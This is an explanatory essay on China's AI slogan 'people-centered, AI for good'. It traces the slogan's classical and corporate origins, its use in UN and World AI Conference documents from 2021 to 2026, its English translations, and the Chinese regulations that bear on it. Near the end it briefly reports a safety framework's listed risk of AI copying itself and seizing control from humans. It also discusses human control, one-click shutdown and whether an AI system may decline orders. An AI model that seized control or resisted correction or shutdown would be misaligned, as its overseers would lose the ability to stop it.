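# "People-Centered, AI for Good" (以人为本、智能向善): China's Slogan as a Target for AI

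## What do the words mean, and where did they come from?

The Chinese government uses the phrase 以人为本、智能向善 (*yi ren wei ben, zhineng xiang shan*) to state what artificial intelligence (AI) should be for. The official English version is "people-centered, AI for good". Chinese diplomats have used the phrase in United Nations forums since 2021. Both halves appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that China published in October 2023. Xi Jinping used a variant of the second half, 向上向善, in July 2026.

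The phrase has two halves of four characters each, a common form for Chinese slogans and proverbs. In 以人为本, 以…为… means "take … as …", 人 means "person" or "people", and 本 means the root of a plant and, by extension, the basis of anything, so the literal meaning is "take people as the root". In 智能向善, 智能 means "intelligence" and is short here for 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. 向 means "toward" and 善 means moral goodness, so this half literally means "intelligence toward the good".

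向善 describes a direction. People who use it are not claiming that AI is already good or saying how far it has to go. In everyday Chinese, the expression describes people who turn to the good themselves, such as a reformed criminal who 改恶向善, "gives up evil and turns to the good". When the subject is AI, it is unclear who or what should turn. It could be the technology, in which case an AI system should itself have good dispositions. It could also be the companies that build AI, or the people and governments that use it. These demands differ because, if only users had to be good, a tool with no dispositions could satisfy the phrase, but a well-behaved system used by a swindler would not. A Chinese philosophy article, *The Civilizational Narrative of the Governance Logic of "People-Centered" Promoting "AI for Good"*, distinguishes a side of 智能向善 that concerns things from one that concerns people,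 and puts more weight on people. Most Chinese officials and executives who have explained the phrase also put more weight on people.

### Two kinds of "people-centered"

以人为本 is the much older half of the slogan. It appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of writings on statecraft named after Guan Zhong, a minister of the seventh century BC. The chapter 霸言, on how a ruler achieves supremacy over other states, has the line 夫霸王之所始也，以人为本, which means that the work of a hegemon or king begins with taking people as the root. The passage continues that the state is secure if the root is in order and in danger if the root is in disorder. In this advice to a ruler about the foundations of power, people matter because the state rests on them, which is a weaker claim than that the state exists for their sake. Modern writers tend to read the phrase more generously. Wang and Zhang, in *The "Possibility"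 and "Oughtness" of AI Development from the Perspective of Science*, list it among the principles of traditional Chinese culture that could help reconcile what AI can do with what it ought to do.

Hu Jintao, who led the Communist Party from 2002 to 2012, made the old words a Party slogan. The Central Committee adopted 以人为本 in October 2003 as part of a new approach to development, which was partly a correction to years of chasing growth figures. At the 2007 Party congress, Hu called 以人为本 the core of his "Scientific Outlook on Development". The official English version of his speech translated the phrase as "putting people first".

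Xi Jinping's own formula, which entered Party documents in 2015, is 以人民为中心, "take *the* people as the center". It uses 人民, "the people", instead of 人, which means any human being. 人民 is the political body in whose name the Party governs, and the Party has not always counted everyone in it. Mao Zedong taught in 1957 that its membership changes from one period to the next and excludes enemies of socialism. The official English version of Xi's report to the 2017 congress translates 以人民为中心 as "people-centered", and translators now commonly use the same English for 以人为本, which hides the difference. "Human-centered" would have fitted 以人为本 at least as well and could not have been mistaken for Xi's formula.

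How much the difference between 人 and 人民 matters is debatable. Hu explained 以人为本 as development for and by the people (人民), so Party usage never strictly separated the two words. In documents on AI, though, the surrounding words usually suggest that 人 means human beings in general. The clearest early case is the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, a state expert body, issued on September 25, 2021. An English translation of the committee's announcement, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), renders 以人为本 as "people-centered". The committee began its first requirement, advancing human welfare, with the phrase, alongside shared human values, human rights and the fundamental interests of humanity. It addressed the norms to the people and organizations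 that manage, develop, supply or use AI.

In 2021, keeping AI under human control was a separate requirement, fourth on the committee's list of six. It included people's right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and shut a system down. Chinese diplomats later made human control part of 以人为本. China's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, explains the two halves of the slogan separately. 以人为本 covers human responsibility, human control of weapons, dignity and human rights, and "humanity's common values" (the official list of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom). Here 人 plainly means human beings as opposed to machines. Under 智能向善, military uses of AI should help to keep the peace, comply with international law and reduce collateral casualties.

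Domestic writing can pair 智能向善 with 以人民为中心 instead of 以人为本. Lu and Zhang (2026) do so in the keywords of *中国式现代化视域下人工智能发展的价值旨归*, an article on the values behind China's AI development, and stress that AI policy should benefit the people. In official English, this pair would also read "people-centered, AI for good".

### From a company motto to a principle of state

None of the 25 articles in the Chinese text of the 2021 norms, the committee's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, contains 智能向善. The closest is Article 18, which promotes "well-intentioned use" (善意使用) and so attributes the goodness to the user. By then, businesses had been using the language of 向善 for some years, above all Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat.

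Tencent's phrase was 科技向善 ("technology toward the good"), or "Tech for Good" in English. Si Xiao, who heads the company's research institute, started a project under that name, according to a biography, CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). Tencent put the English phrase on the cover of its social responsibility report for 2018, *Tech for Good* (2019). On May 6, 2019, its chief executive, Ma Huateng, told a government-backed summit on digital China that he hoped 科技向善 would become Tencent's vision and mission. Chen (2019) reported for the news site Huanqiu that Ma wanted people to use technology well and avoid abusing it, and wanted technology to solve the problems its development causes.

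Tencent had applied the idea to AI a few days earlier. *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (Lau, 2019) recounts how Seng Yee Lau, a senior Tencent executive, presented "AI for Good" as the AI form of the company's mission at a summit in Dubai that ended on May 1. A first-person Chinese essay about the speech, carried by Huanqiu (2019), gives the speech's title as AI向善 ("AI toward the good"), which differs from 智能向善 only in the word for AI. According to the essay, innovation is neither good nor bad in itself, and the key is the people who use it. The essay also calls for a global framework that is 以人为本, so that the gains from AI reach everyone. Both parts of the later state slogan therefore appear in one company text from 2019, though paragraphs apart. Toward the end, the essay also lists four qualities for AI systems themselves: comprehensible, controllable, available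 and reliable.

Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019) announced the company's new mission and vision in November 2019. It described using technology for good as a human decision: "Technology is a tool, the use of technology for good is a conscious choice." Its examples included AI that helped to find abducted children and limits on how long minors could play Tencent's games. The Chinese motto, which opens Tencent's 2019 social responsibility report, is 用户为本，科技向善: "users as the root, technology toward the good". Replacing "users" with "people" and "technology" with "intelligence" gives the government's phrase. The match is so close that borrowing seems likely, but it isn't proof, since 以人为本 was already a stock expression that Tencent itself had adapted, and the government may simply have joined two phrases already in use.

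Similar phrases were in circulation in 2019 and 2020. In October 2019, the state-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen held a forum titled "AI as a force for good", where Johnson (2019), in *WIC2019*, spoke for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU is the United Nations agency that runs a programme called "AI for Good". AI向善 was a topic at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2020, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020). Ma spoke there, and Kankanews (2020) reported him as saying that Tencent had to achieve AI向善 and that making AI comprehensible, controllable, available and reliable was a task for the whole of society.

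The earliest datable text that joins the two halves of the state slogan is about military AI. On December 13, 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, presented a position paper on the subject in Geneva, at a review conference of the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. According to the summary in Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021), Li asked countries to uphold "the principle of 以人为本、智能向善", to keep military AI within international humanitarian law, and to prevent indiscriminate killing and misuse. The quoted principle has the exact wording of the later slogan, so neither the Initiative of October 2023 nor the position papers and speeches in between coined it. An earlier example may yet turn up, because 智能向善 was an easy phrase to coin once 科技向善 and AI向善 were current.

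The official English version of Li's paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), expands the principle into a longer list. Countries that build or use AI weapons should keep to "AI for good" as a principle, put people's well-being "front and center", and respect both humanity's common values and the ethical norms of particular nations or regions. Most of this was already in the committee's Ethical Norms three months earlier, which listed people-centeredness, shared human values, human rights and national or regional ethics. The December list adds "AI for good" and omits human rights. The wording doesn't show whether this change was deliberate, and the next sentence does require compliance with humanitarian law. The 2025 submission on military AI includes human rights again, under 以人为本.

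Company and state language openly overlapped in March 2022, when the Party and the government issued a joint opinion on ethics in science and technology. The opinion called for a culture of "science and technology for good" (Zhu and Chen, 2022, *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future*), which is Tencent's phrase 科技向善. A second position paper followed in November, this time on AI ethics in general. *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022) dates its release to November 16 and places it in a series with the 2021 norms and the March opinion. Zeng Yi was well placed to see the connection because he was a member of the committee that had issued the norms.

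The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) extended the pair beyond the military setting. It opens by advocating "a people-centered approach and the principle of AI for good" for AI as a whole. It then says governments should put ethics first, prohibit unlawful uses, and require developers to reduce bias and keep AI under human control, which makes the AI system something for others to control.

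On July 18, 2023, three months before the Initiative, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, named "people-oriented and AI for good" as the basic principles for regulating AI in a speech to the Security Council (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He compared AI to a double-edged sword, whose good or evil depends on how people use and regulate it, as Tencent had in 2019. But he also wanted the two principles to stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse", and warned that its effects might exceed what humans can grasp. The two images do not fit together well, because a horse can move on its own and a sword cannot. If AI is like the horse, there is reason to care about how it is trained as well as how people use it.

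### The English versions

Chinese officials and state media have not settled on one English wording, least of all for the second half.

| Date | Occasion | 以人为本 | 智能向善 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Military AI paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "put people's well-being front and center" | "AI for good" |
| December 2021 | Spokesperson on that paper, CGTN | not quoted | "smart for good" |
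| November 2022 | AI ethics paper, Chinese government | "people-centered approach" | "AI for good" |
| July 2023 | Security Council, Zhang | "people-oriented" | "AI for good" |
| October 2023 | Spokesperson on the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "people-centered approach" | "developing AI for the good of humanity" |
| November 2025 | Weapons convention paper, Chinese government | "people centered" | "AI for good" |

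"Smart for good" comes from state broadcaster CGTN's report on a press briefing, *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). The translation is clumsy but understandable, since 智能 is also the "smart" in the Chinese word for smartphone. "Intelligence for good" would be the most literal translation, but none of these texts uses it, perhaps because English readers might take "intelligence" to mean spying.

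The longest version changes the meaning most. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), "developing AI for the good of humanity" implies a developer, so AI no longer moves toward anything by itself. It also turns 善, a word for moral goodness, into a benefit to humanity. For the purpose that AI development should keep to, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* uses only 智能向善, in quotation marks, a phrase that mentions neither a developer nor a beneficiary.

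By 2025 "AI for good" had become a set label. The Chinese government's *Working paper* (2025) for the weapons convention refers to "the principles of people centered and AI for good". The phrase is barely grammatical in English, but it matches, term for term, 以人为本 and 智能向善 in the Chinese version, *工作文件* (2025). "AI for good" is also the name of the ITU's programme, but the Chinese names differ, at least in the agency's own magazine. There, ITU's *人工智能（AI）惠及人类* (2020) translates the programme's name with a phrase meaning "artificial intelligence benefits humanity", which shares only the word for intelligence with 智能向善.

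## How has the slogan been used from 2023 to 2026?

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has eleven clauses and never puts the two halves of the slogan together. "A people-centered approach" is in the first clause and "developing AI for good" is in the third. The second clause, on sovereignty, says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order".

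Because the two halves of the slogan appear separately in the Initiative, each has its own content. People-centered AI should increase human wellbeing, keep society safe, respect "the rights and interests of humanity" and help with problems such as climate change. In the English version, 社会安全 (the safety of society) is translated as "social security", which an English reader might take to mean pensions. The term "human rights" does not appear in the Initiative. "Rights and interests" (权益) is a looser term, and here it refers to those of humanity as a whole.

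The clause on "AI for good" is mostly about security. Under it, countries should respect international law and humanity's common values, and work together against misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals. Countries, "especially major countries", should also be prudent with military AI. Human control appears only in the fifth clause, as a task for developers, alongside risk testing and explainability. So in 2023 human control was not part of either half of the slogan, but China's 2025 submission on military AI put it under 以人为本 ("people-centered").

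The Chinese text uses the same words, 应坚持 ("should keep to"), for both halves, but the translators wrote "should" for the people-centered approach and "must" for AI for good. The difference has no legal effect, since the Initiative is a list of proposals by one government. China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Circulation puts a text on the record but commits no other country to it. Zhang requested circulation under five agenda items, including cybercrime and the treaty against biological weapons, which fits the security content of the third clause better than the development content of the first.

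### The UN resolution

Using the slogan at the UN General Assembly was harder, because other governments had to accept the wording. On July 1, 2024, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building, which means helping countries, especially developing ones, gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. According to the UN's catalogue, the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Like most Assembly resolutions, it isn't binding.

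The June 25 draft, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), had 28 sponsors, including China, Zambia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Cuba and Iran, but no Western country. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* reports that by adoption it had more than 140, including the United States. The US sponsorship reciprocated China's co-sponsorship of the first UN resolution on AI, which the United States led in March 2024.

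The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) includes both halves of the slogan in English, but in altered form and no longer as a pair. Both are in a single paragraph of the preamble, and neither is in the fifteen numbered paragraphs where the Assembly makes its requests. "AI for good" has become "the principle of artificial intelligence for good for all". "People-centred" now describes the "information society" that countries want to build, a phrase UN members had used since a 2003 summit on the subject. The preamble describes AI systems themselves as "human-centric", followed by reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive.

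That list comes from the American-led resolution of March. In the UN's Chinese version, AI systems must be 以人为本, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, in the same order. The UN's translators had therefore used 以人为本 for an American-led demand before China's own resolution reached the Assembly, and it would be the natural choice for the July list too. The March text has no similar precedent for 智能向善. Like the ITU's own magazine, it translates the name of the "AI for Good" platform without 向善, as 人工智能造福人类 ("AI benefits humanity").

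China Daily's *每日一词* (2024), a daily column on English vocabulary, summarized the resolution as stressing three principles for AI development: 以人为本, 智能向善 and 造福人类 ("benefiting humanity"). This presents parts of one preamble paragraph as the resolution's main message and reunites the two halves of the slogan, which the English text had separated. Xinhua, the state news agency, then seems to have translated the Chinese summary back into English. Its *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) rendered the middle principle as "promoting beneficial intelligence", and its *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) rendered it as "promote the greater good". Neither report uses "AI for good", although the phrase appears in the resolution.

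The paragraph had reached its final form by June 25, so any bargaining over it took place earlier. Xinhua reports four rounds of consultations and quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, as saying that China had "actively taken on board" reasonable suggestions. The slogan's content changed a good deal from the Initiative. The same preamble paragraph rules out military AI as a subject, while "AI for good" had included military prudence in 2023. It has no list of humanity's common values, but it requires "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", whereas the Initiative had avoided the term "human rights". If China accepted more human rights language to win 140 sponsors, other governments gained something by signing, at least on paper.

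### From Shanghai to "for Good and for All"

A few days later, China could use its own wording again. Chen Jining, the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai, announced the Shanghai Declaration at the opening of the World AI Conference. China has issued several of its AI governance documents at this yearly event. The theme that year was "Governing AI for good and for all" (New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024)).

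The English text of the declaration, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is full of phrases such as "we agree" and "we decide", but it names no signatories and creates no duties. It joins both halves of the slogan in one sentence, which calls on every country to take "a people-centred approach" and follow "the principle of AI for good". The same sentence also covers equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries in developing and using AI. The Initiative had put equality in separate clauses, with an equal right to develop and use AI in the fourth, directly after "AI for good", and equal rights, opportunities and rules in the eleventh.

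The slogan appears in the declaration's section on promoting AI development, next to the right of every country to develop independently and to write AI laws that suit its own conditions. The later section on safety has its own language about human decision-making and supervision.

A skeptic could object that a "people-centred" principle has become one about states. Equal rights for countries do not guarantee anything to the people in them, and a government could invoke its equal right to AI while using AI against its own citizens. But Fu had offered a reason to connect countries' access with people's interests when he introduced the UN resolution. According to Xinhua, he said that people in most countries, above all developing ones, could not yet "truly access, use and benefit from AI". If a country cannot get chips, models or trained engineers, its people go without too. This argument soundly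 supports access for countries as a condition for serving people, but it does not cover what governments should then do with that access.

In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a plan for following up the resolution. He spoke in New York at a meeting that China and Zambia had called during the General Assembly's annual debate. The plan's English title is *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024). The Chinese title, 人工智能能力建设普惠计划, includes 普惠 ("benefiting everyone"), which accounts for "for All", but has nothing that corresponds to "for Good". The translators presumably took that phrase from the theme of the Shanghai conference two months before.

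The addition spread to Russian after China sent the plan to the UN in October. The UN's translators worked from the English, so the Russian version of China's letter also has "for good and for all" (*во благо и для всех*). A Russian diplomat therefore read a moral claim in the title that a reader of the Chinese original would not have seen. Most people would agree that a plan to spread the benefits of AI has something to do with the good, but the translation shows that "AI for good" is only loosely tied to 智能向善 in English and can appear where the Chinese phrase is absent.

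China offered the plan without negotiating its text with other governments. It did the same with the next large document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it put forward at the World AI Conference in July 2025. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, dates a shift from statements of principle to institutions, training and concrete projects to the Action Plan. The report also acknowledges, as official texts do not, that different cultures interpret and rank AI ethics principles such as 以人为本 differently, which causes real conflict when countries try to write and apply common standards.

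### Xi's new wording in 2026

In his speech at the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026, Xi replaced 智能向善, the phrase officials had used, with 向上向善, "upward and toward the good". He used the new phrase three times and never used the old one. In the central passage of the bilingual text, he said all countries should hold to the idea of 以人为本、向上向善, translated in the official English as "take a people-centered approach and develop AI for the positive and for good".

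The Party had long used 向上向善 to describe people. In his report to the 2017 Party congress, Xi wanted to inspire citizens to pursue it, care for their parents and be loyal to the country. The phrase suggests someone who keeps improving in both ability and character. When it is applied to AI, 上 ("up") adds an idea of progress, which fits a speech that presents AI as an engine of growth. The phrase also drops 智能, the word for AI. 智能向善 names AI as the thing that should turn toward the good, while 向上向善 takes its subject from the surrounding sentence. At the start and end of the speech, the phrase describes the direction in which AI should develop. In the central passage, it is an idea for countries to hold, and in the English version it is countries that "develop AI".

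This may not mean much, since "for the positive" is awkward English for 向上 and the translators may have had no better word. The day after the speech, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, put Xi's version in the headline of a commentary, *推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (2026). Its commentators follow the leader's wording closely. But the conference's concluding document, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (Beijing Review, 2026), kept the familiar English in its list of four principles: "people-centered approach, AI for good, fairness and inclusiveness, and collaborative governance". On the evidence of that one week, 向上向善 is a variant with Xi's backing that hasn't displaced "AI for good" in documents for foreigners.

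A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and participants need not sign it. The presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended this meeting, as did the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and representatives of more than 100 countries and international organizations. After the four principles, the statement discusses the unequal distribution of AI resources and power. Its first numbered points cover innovation, AI across industries and open-source software.

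Xi linked his version of the slogan to "shared prosperity and common security". He also discussed the values of AI and human control, and made some verifiable promises. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, set up AI application centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. The course places come to about 1,000 a year across all developing countries, which is modest compared with the language around them. The weather system could matter more if it works and the recipient countries can run it.

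He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai, a year after China proposed it. *Qiushi* describes it as the world's first intergovernmental organization for AI. Its purpose is to help countries of the Global South develop, use and govern AI, and its stated principle is 向善普惠, "toward the good and benefiting everyone". The principle does not include 以人为本. Whether or not by design, it matches "for good and for all" in the English title of the 2024 capacity-building plan, whose Chinese title had only 普惠, "benefiting everyone".

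Over the three years, the company that the slogan keeps has changed more than its words.

| Date | Document | Status | Wording | What the wording is attached to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Initiative | Proposal by China | 以人为本 and 智能向善, in separate clauses | Wellbeing; international law, crime and military restraint |
| July 2024 | UN resolution | Non-binding, adopted without a vote | "people-centred"; "artificial intelligence for good for all" | Trustworthy AI and human rights |
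| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | Declaration without named signatories | "people-centred approach"; "AI for good" | Equal rights for countries |
| September 2024 | Capacity-building plan | Offer by China | 普惠; "for Good and for All" | Help for developing countries |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech | Policy speech | 以人为本、向上向善 | Prosperity and security |
| July 2026 | Chair's Statement | Host's account | "people-centered approach, AI for good" | Fairness and joint governance |

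In 2023 "AI for good" mainly meant keeping AI from people who would misuse it and limiting its military use. From 2024 it mostly accompanied demands about who gets AI. China's 2025 papers on military AI and weapons still use both halves of the slogan, but the documents China addresses to the whole world now emphasize development.

### Why does China promote the phrase?

Lederer (2024) writes in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that the two UN resolutions showed both powers were "determined to be key players in shaping the future" of AI. On this reading, China promotes language that almost every country can accept because supplying that language gives it influence over the rules. The order of events is consistent with this, since the American resolution passed in March 2024, and by May a spokeswoman for China's UN mission, Tao Wang,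 was describing a Chinese one to reporters, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*.

On the day of adoption, according to Lederer, Fu attacked a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, telling reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The resolution that China had just steered through calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", as the American-led resolution had in March. China could therefore hold the United States to wording it had already accepted twice.

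Fu gave a different account of China's motives. He said China had proposed the resolution because the gap in AI between the developed North and the developing South was widening, and because the UN, as the most representative forum, should be at the center of AI governance. Tao had said in May that most developing countries had yet to benefit fully from AI. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, gives a longer defense in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024). She argues that documents such as the Shanghai Declaration do not restrict cooperation to a select group of countries or shape governance around China's interests. She thinks that because any country can take part, the documents help keep the world's AI rules from splitting into blocs.

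These accounts are compatible. A government can want influence and also believe that poor countries are losing out. The demand for open supply chains serves both China, which is a target of American restrictions, and countries that have no AI industry to restrict. Cai's claim that China's interests do not shape the documents is weak, because the Initiative opposes "unilateral coercive measures" and the disruption of AI supply chains, which is a fair description of how Beijing sees American chip controls. Her point about openness is stronger, because countries could support these texts without leaving any other arrangement, and the United States did support one of them.

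Cai also acknowledged China's weaknesses in 2024. She put it roughly ten months behind the United States in breakthroughs on large language models, and said that its international cooperation was shallow and that it had no rule-making communities comparable to Western alliances. The World AI Cooperation Organization seems to be an answer to the lack of such communities. It also complicates her argument about clubs, because an intergovernmental organization has members, and 向善普惠 will be easier to believe if any country can join.

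## What does "AI for good" require of an AI system?

China's diplomatic texts mostly address governments, so they offer little guidance to an engineer who wants to build a system that satisfies 智能向善. The phrase does not specify who or what should turn to the good, and it has at least three readings. It could apply to the states and people who use AI, to the companies that build and sell it, or to the values of the system itself. Chinese texts support all three readings.

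### Duties for states and users

In 2024 the World Internet Conference published the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, the joint work of fifteen Chinese universities and institutes. One section is headed "Commitment to Intelligence for Good", the literal translation that diplomats had avoided. It is a single sentence on law, common values and preventing misuse, and it nearly repeats the third clause of the Initiative, minus the part about military AI, which the report excludes from its scope.

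All of these duties fall on governments and on people who might misuse AI. A medical chatbot that invented drug doses would not breach any of them. Elsewhere, the researchers discuss hallucinations, biased algorithms and "moral judgment in AI", and they list "aligning values" among the things technology companies already do, but they don't include any of this under "intelligence for good".

Read this narrowly, "AI for good" requires nothing of an AI system. The narrow reading still has some support, since a declaration by states can only commit states, and many of the worst uses of AI depend on who is using it.

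### Duties for companies and their products

China's domestic regulations are more specific. They had been using the phrase 向上向善 ("upward and toward the good") for more than four years when Xi took it up in July 2026.

It first appears in rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, posts and products a user sees. Four agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, put the rules into force in March 2022. Article 6, in DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and direct the use of algorithms "upwards and in the direction of good". "Positive energy" is a Party term for uplifting content that causes the authorities no trouble. Article 11 also requires companies to show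 content that fits mainstream values on front pages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows. Under these rules, whether an algorithm serves good therefore depends partly on the opinions it promotes.

Many of the other articles protect users in ways that have little to do with politics. Companies may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending, or use a customer's habits to charge unfair prices. Users can turn off personalized recommendations. Platforms that assign work, such as food delivery apps, must protect workers' pay and rest. A company that refuses to fix an addictive algorithm risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The article containing 向上向善 has no fine of its own, and officials have to deal with a breach under other laws.

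Su Hua, a co-founder of the video app Kuaishou, has said that algorithms have values because there are people behind them, and that a flaw in an algorithm is a flaw in those values. The regulators assume roughly the same thing. They hold the company responsible for its product and don't ask whether the product is good in any deeper sense.

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, apply the same approach to synthetic media such as deepfakes, cloned voices and AI-written text. Article 4 of the Chinese text puts 向上向善 directly after a duty to keep to the correct political direction, the correct guidance of public opinion and correct values. Companies must check their users' real identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, and refute rumors when they find that someone has used the service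 to spread false information. They must also put a technical mark in the output, and add a visible label where the public might take synthetic material for real. Labeling promotes honesty under almost any political system, but a duty to keep to the correct political direction is useful mainly to the government that defines it.

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, use 向上向善 only to describe content that the state encourages. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits them from generating content that incites subversion, harms the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is false and harmful. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and to make output more accurate and reliable. Under Article 14, a company that finds illegal content must stop generating it and correct the problem through measures such as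 further training of the model. Because further training can change how a model answers all its users, this rule about content is also a rule about the AI system.

None of these three regulations contains 以人为本 or 智能向善. Both halves of the slogan appear in English at the start of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote to implement the Initiative. The framework lists many risks, then measures for developers, companies and users. Developers should make AI systems easier to explain, keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, and remove features that people might abuse. AI systems in key sectors should have emergency controls.

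The last risk on the list is that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The technical measures in the matching section are limited to filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, plus the emergency controls. In 2024 the committee described the risk of losing control of an AI system but proposed little about how to give one good aims.

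Version 2.0, from September 2025, goes further by adding an appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix puts human control first, with people keeping "the final decision-making authority" (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). For extreme situations, the committee suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". The appendix also calls for value alignment, meaning that an AI system's behavior should match human values (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Jiang quotes Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as saying that with version 2.0 China was responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good".

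| Text | Binding? | Relevant wording | Link to the slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules, in force March 2022 | Yes | Use of algorithms should be 向上向善 | None |
| Synthetic media rules, in force January 2023 | Yes | Services should be 向上向善 | None |
| Generative AI measures, in force August 2023 | Yes | The state encourages 向上向善 content | None |
| Safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | No | "People-centered approach"; "developing AI for good" | Cites both halves |
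| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | Human control; value alignment | Refers back to the Initiative |

So the slogan appears in the nonbinding framework but not in the rules that bind companies. Voluntary promises are also closer to the slogan than the law is. When its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) came out at the World AI Conference, CAICT, a government research institute, presented it as proof of the industry's resolve to help AI develop "toward the good" (向善).

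Foreign delegates in Shanghai heard Xi's new wording, 向上向善, as "for the positive and for good", but a compliance officer at a Chinese internet company would have recognized a phrase that appears in the regulations alongside mainstream values and correct political direction. Xi may not have had the regulations in mind, since the phrase is common and much of the speech was about growth and cooperation. Still, the regulations are the best evidence of what Chinese officials ask for when they apply the phrase to products.

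### The values of the system itself

The same speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, does contain one sentence about what an AI system is like: "We must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values" (Xi, 2026). The Chinese word for "values", 价值观, ordinarily refers to a person's outlook. The sentence comes in a passage about culture, where Xi warned that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations. One worry behind it is probably that a few foreign models will spread their makers' values around the world.

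In his previous point, on risk, Xi called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always under human control. Later he compared it to a "fine steed" that should gallop fast and steadily. China's 2023 speech to the Security Council had used the image of a runaway horse.

Training gives a language model tendencies that a tool like a hammer lacks, such as which requests it refuses, whether it admits uncertainty, and whose side of a dispute it presents first. One can call these tendencies values without supposing that the model feels anything. People shape them, and the model can remain a tool, so to that extent Xi's two demands are compatible.

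Human control and good values conflict when the person in control gives a bad order. Suppose an official tells an AI system to write a false accusation against a neighbor. A mere tool would comply, but a system whose values included justice would refuse, leaving the official with a little less control. Xi did not rank the two demands. One workable compromise is that a system may decline to help with something but must never resist when people correct it or switch it off. People would then keep the power to stop AI but give up part of the power to direct it. Version 2.0 of the safety framework includes both human control and value alignment. It lists control first, but that order doesn't establish which takes priority when they conflict.

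Chinese researchers disagree about how much the goodness in the phrase has to do with the technology itself. Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory on human-machine interaction in Beijing, told Global Times' *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023) that AI is "at most, an advanced tool". In his view, the essence of "technology for good" is the goodness of humans. He also acknowledged that technology is a fact about the material world while goodness is a moral demand, and that it is debatable whether one can derive the demand from the fact. Because he places the goodness in people, he wants clear lines of responsibility, reliable human control of research, and training for users.

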